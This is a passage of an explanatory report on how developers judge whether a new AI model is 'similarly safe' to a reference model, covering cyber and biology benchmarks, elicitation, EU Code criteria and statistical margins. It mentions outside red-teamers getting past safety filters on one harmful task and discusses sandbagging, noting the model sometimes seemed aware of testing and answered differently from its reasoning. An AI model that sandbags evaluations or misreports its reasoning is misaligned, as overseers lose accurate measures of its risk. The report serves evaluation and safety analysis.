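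The comparison with Mythos 5 only partly justifies this change. Anthropic unblocked finding bugs in source code, where the two models are almost equal, and kept blocking exploitation, where Opus 5 is far behind. It mainly argues that finding bugs this way helps defenders more than attackers. Opus 5's weakness at exploitation supports the decision indirectly, since a vulnerability is less useful to someone who can't exploit it.

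Three outside companies also tried to get past the filters. One, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful test tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. The other two completed none. These results matter for the safety claim because strong filters limit the damage if Anthropic has underestimated the model.

In biology, Opus 5 has protections similar to those of Opus 4.8, and it answers requests that Fable 5's stricter filters block. If Opus 5 were as capable as Mythos 5 in biology, those filters would achieve much less, because blocked requests would go to an equally capable model with less strict filters.

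### Why a low score is weak evidence of low ability

A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a low score may only show that the tester didn't find the right way to ask. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time measurement as a lower bound.

One cause of low scores is too little effort. An attacker who can check whether an exploit works can keep trying until one does. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

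1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Opus 5 produced a complete exploit in 52.4% of its attempts on Firefox. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 89% of the time, about as often as a single attempt by Mythos 5. The true figure is probably lower because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. Even so, a gap in single-attempt scores can greatly overstate the gap in what an attacker could achieve.

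Evaluators guard against this by allowing more attempts, time and tokens until the score stops rising. Anthropic ran an extra version of ExploitBench in which the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps toward a full attack. The UK institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and still thought a higher limit would probably improve the results. Developers have sometimes done much less. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's version history that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

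A harness can also suit one model better than another. In the RNA test, both models could study earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Giving both the same material was a reasonable way to keep the test equal, but it may have suited Mythos 5 better. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the benchmark's own harness with longer time limits and did not build one to raise scores, though a skilled attacker might. A tester can reduce this risk by developing a separate harness for each model on the same budget.

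Refusals during testing are easier to deal with. Anthropic turned off Opus 5's filters for its cybersecurity tests, so the scores didn't include blocked requests or a fallback model's work. A model can still refuse because of its training, so for biology Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version without that training and reported the highest score any version achieved on each test.

The hardest problem is sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and deliberately performs below its ability. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, or train the model briefly on similar tasks. If a little training causes a sudden jump in the score, the model probably had the ability already. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5. But the model often seemed to know it was being tested, and it sometimes gave a different answer from the one it had reached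 in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning is not a complete safeguard.

### The EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has formal criteria for this kind of argument. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. A developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

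The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of it. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
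- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. It also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testing for that risk before release, and the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterward. But the Code doesn't allow weaker safeguards just because two models have similar abilities. Weaker safeguards are a difference that could increase the risk, so a developer who relaxes them has to show that the risk stays about the same.

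Opus 5 shows how the criteria could work. If Mythos 5 were the safe reference model, Opus 5 would meet the benchmark condition on all the cybersecurity tests in the table above. In biology, its 3-point lead on the virology questions would count against it unless Anthropic could show that the lead was negligible or didn't matter for the risk. Mythos 5 is also a questionable reference because only selected partners can use it, while anyone can use Opus 5, and the Code treats how a developer distributes a model as a possible source of risk.

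### When developers have to test again

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale. According to the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must also update its report to the EU's AI Office when there are reasonable grounds to think its safety case no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months, but a model that is similarly safe or safer for every risk is exempt.

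The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force when Opus 5 came out sets absolute thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic regularly publishes reports assessing the risks of all its models, and explains in each new model's system card how that model changes that assessment. It can limit the testing of models behind the frontier, as it did for Opus 5 in biology. In the policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

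According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI also combines cheap, scalable tests with less frequent "deep dives". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release.

The burden of proof can differ even when two rules sound similar. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. A model that was only possibly more capable would not have needed a report. Uncertainty has the opposite effect under the EU Code, because a model is exempt only if the developer can justify the exemption. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier system with risk reports that cover all its deployed models.

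Risk can also grow gradually over repeated comparisons. If each of ten new models is 1 point more capable than the one before, the last is 10 points above the original, even though each step looks negligible. The Code appears to limit this by requiring newer reference models to have completed a full assessment, so a model that used the exemption shouldn't serve as the reference for the next one.

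### What a negligible margin would require

The Code doesn't define "negligible". If it meant that no measured score could be higher, an equally capable model would fail each benchmark about half the time and would pass all of ten independent benchmarks only about once in 1,000 tries.

If closeness meant "no statistically significant increase", small tests could make dangerous models look safe. When the difference in scores has a standard error of 5 points, a candidate that is truly 5 points more capable has a 74% chance of showing no significant increase in a one-sided test at the 5% level. For example, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, which Anthropic calls statistically indistinguishable. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals are compatible with a lead of up to about 6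 points for Opus 5.

A reversed non-inferiority test suits the required safety margin better. The candidate passes only if the upper end of the 90% interval for its lead is below the largest acceptable lead (the margin). If two equally capable models get different results on one task in five, an 80% chance of passing takes about 495 tasks with a 5-point margin, 3,100 with a 2-point margin and 12,400 with a 1-point margin. The Code calls for "light-weight" benchmarks, which are rarely that large, and the candidate has to pass on all of them. A candidate that is truly 10 points behind needs only about 100 tasks for the same chance of passing, even with a 1-point margin.

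On OSS-Fuzz, the percentage of targets in which Opus 5 found vulnerabilities was 0.6 points lower than for Mythos 5. By the unpaired formula, the upper limit for Mythos 5's true lead is 2.7 points if the 830 targets are independent, or about 5.6 if targets from the same project always give the same result. Opus 5 would fail a test of closeness with a margin of 1 or 2 points, although a paired analysis might narrow the range. On the virology questions, Opus 5 would fail with any margin below 3 points, however many questions there were, because Mythos 5's measured lead is already that large.

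The margin also has to reflect how much harm an extra success could do. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 produced four complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13, a difference of only about 1 percentage point in success rate. When successes are this rare and serious, even a 1-point margin could be too wide.
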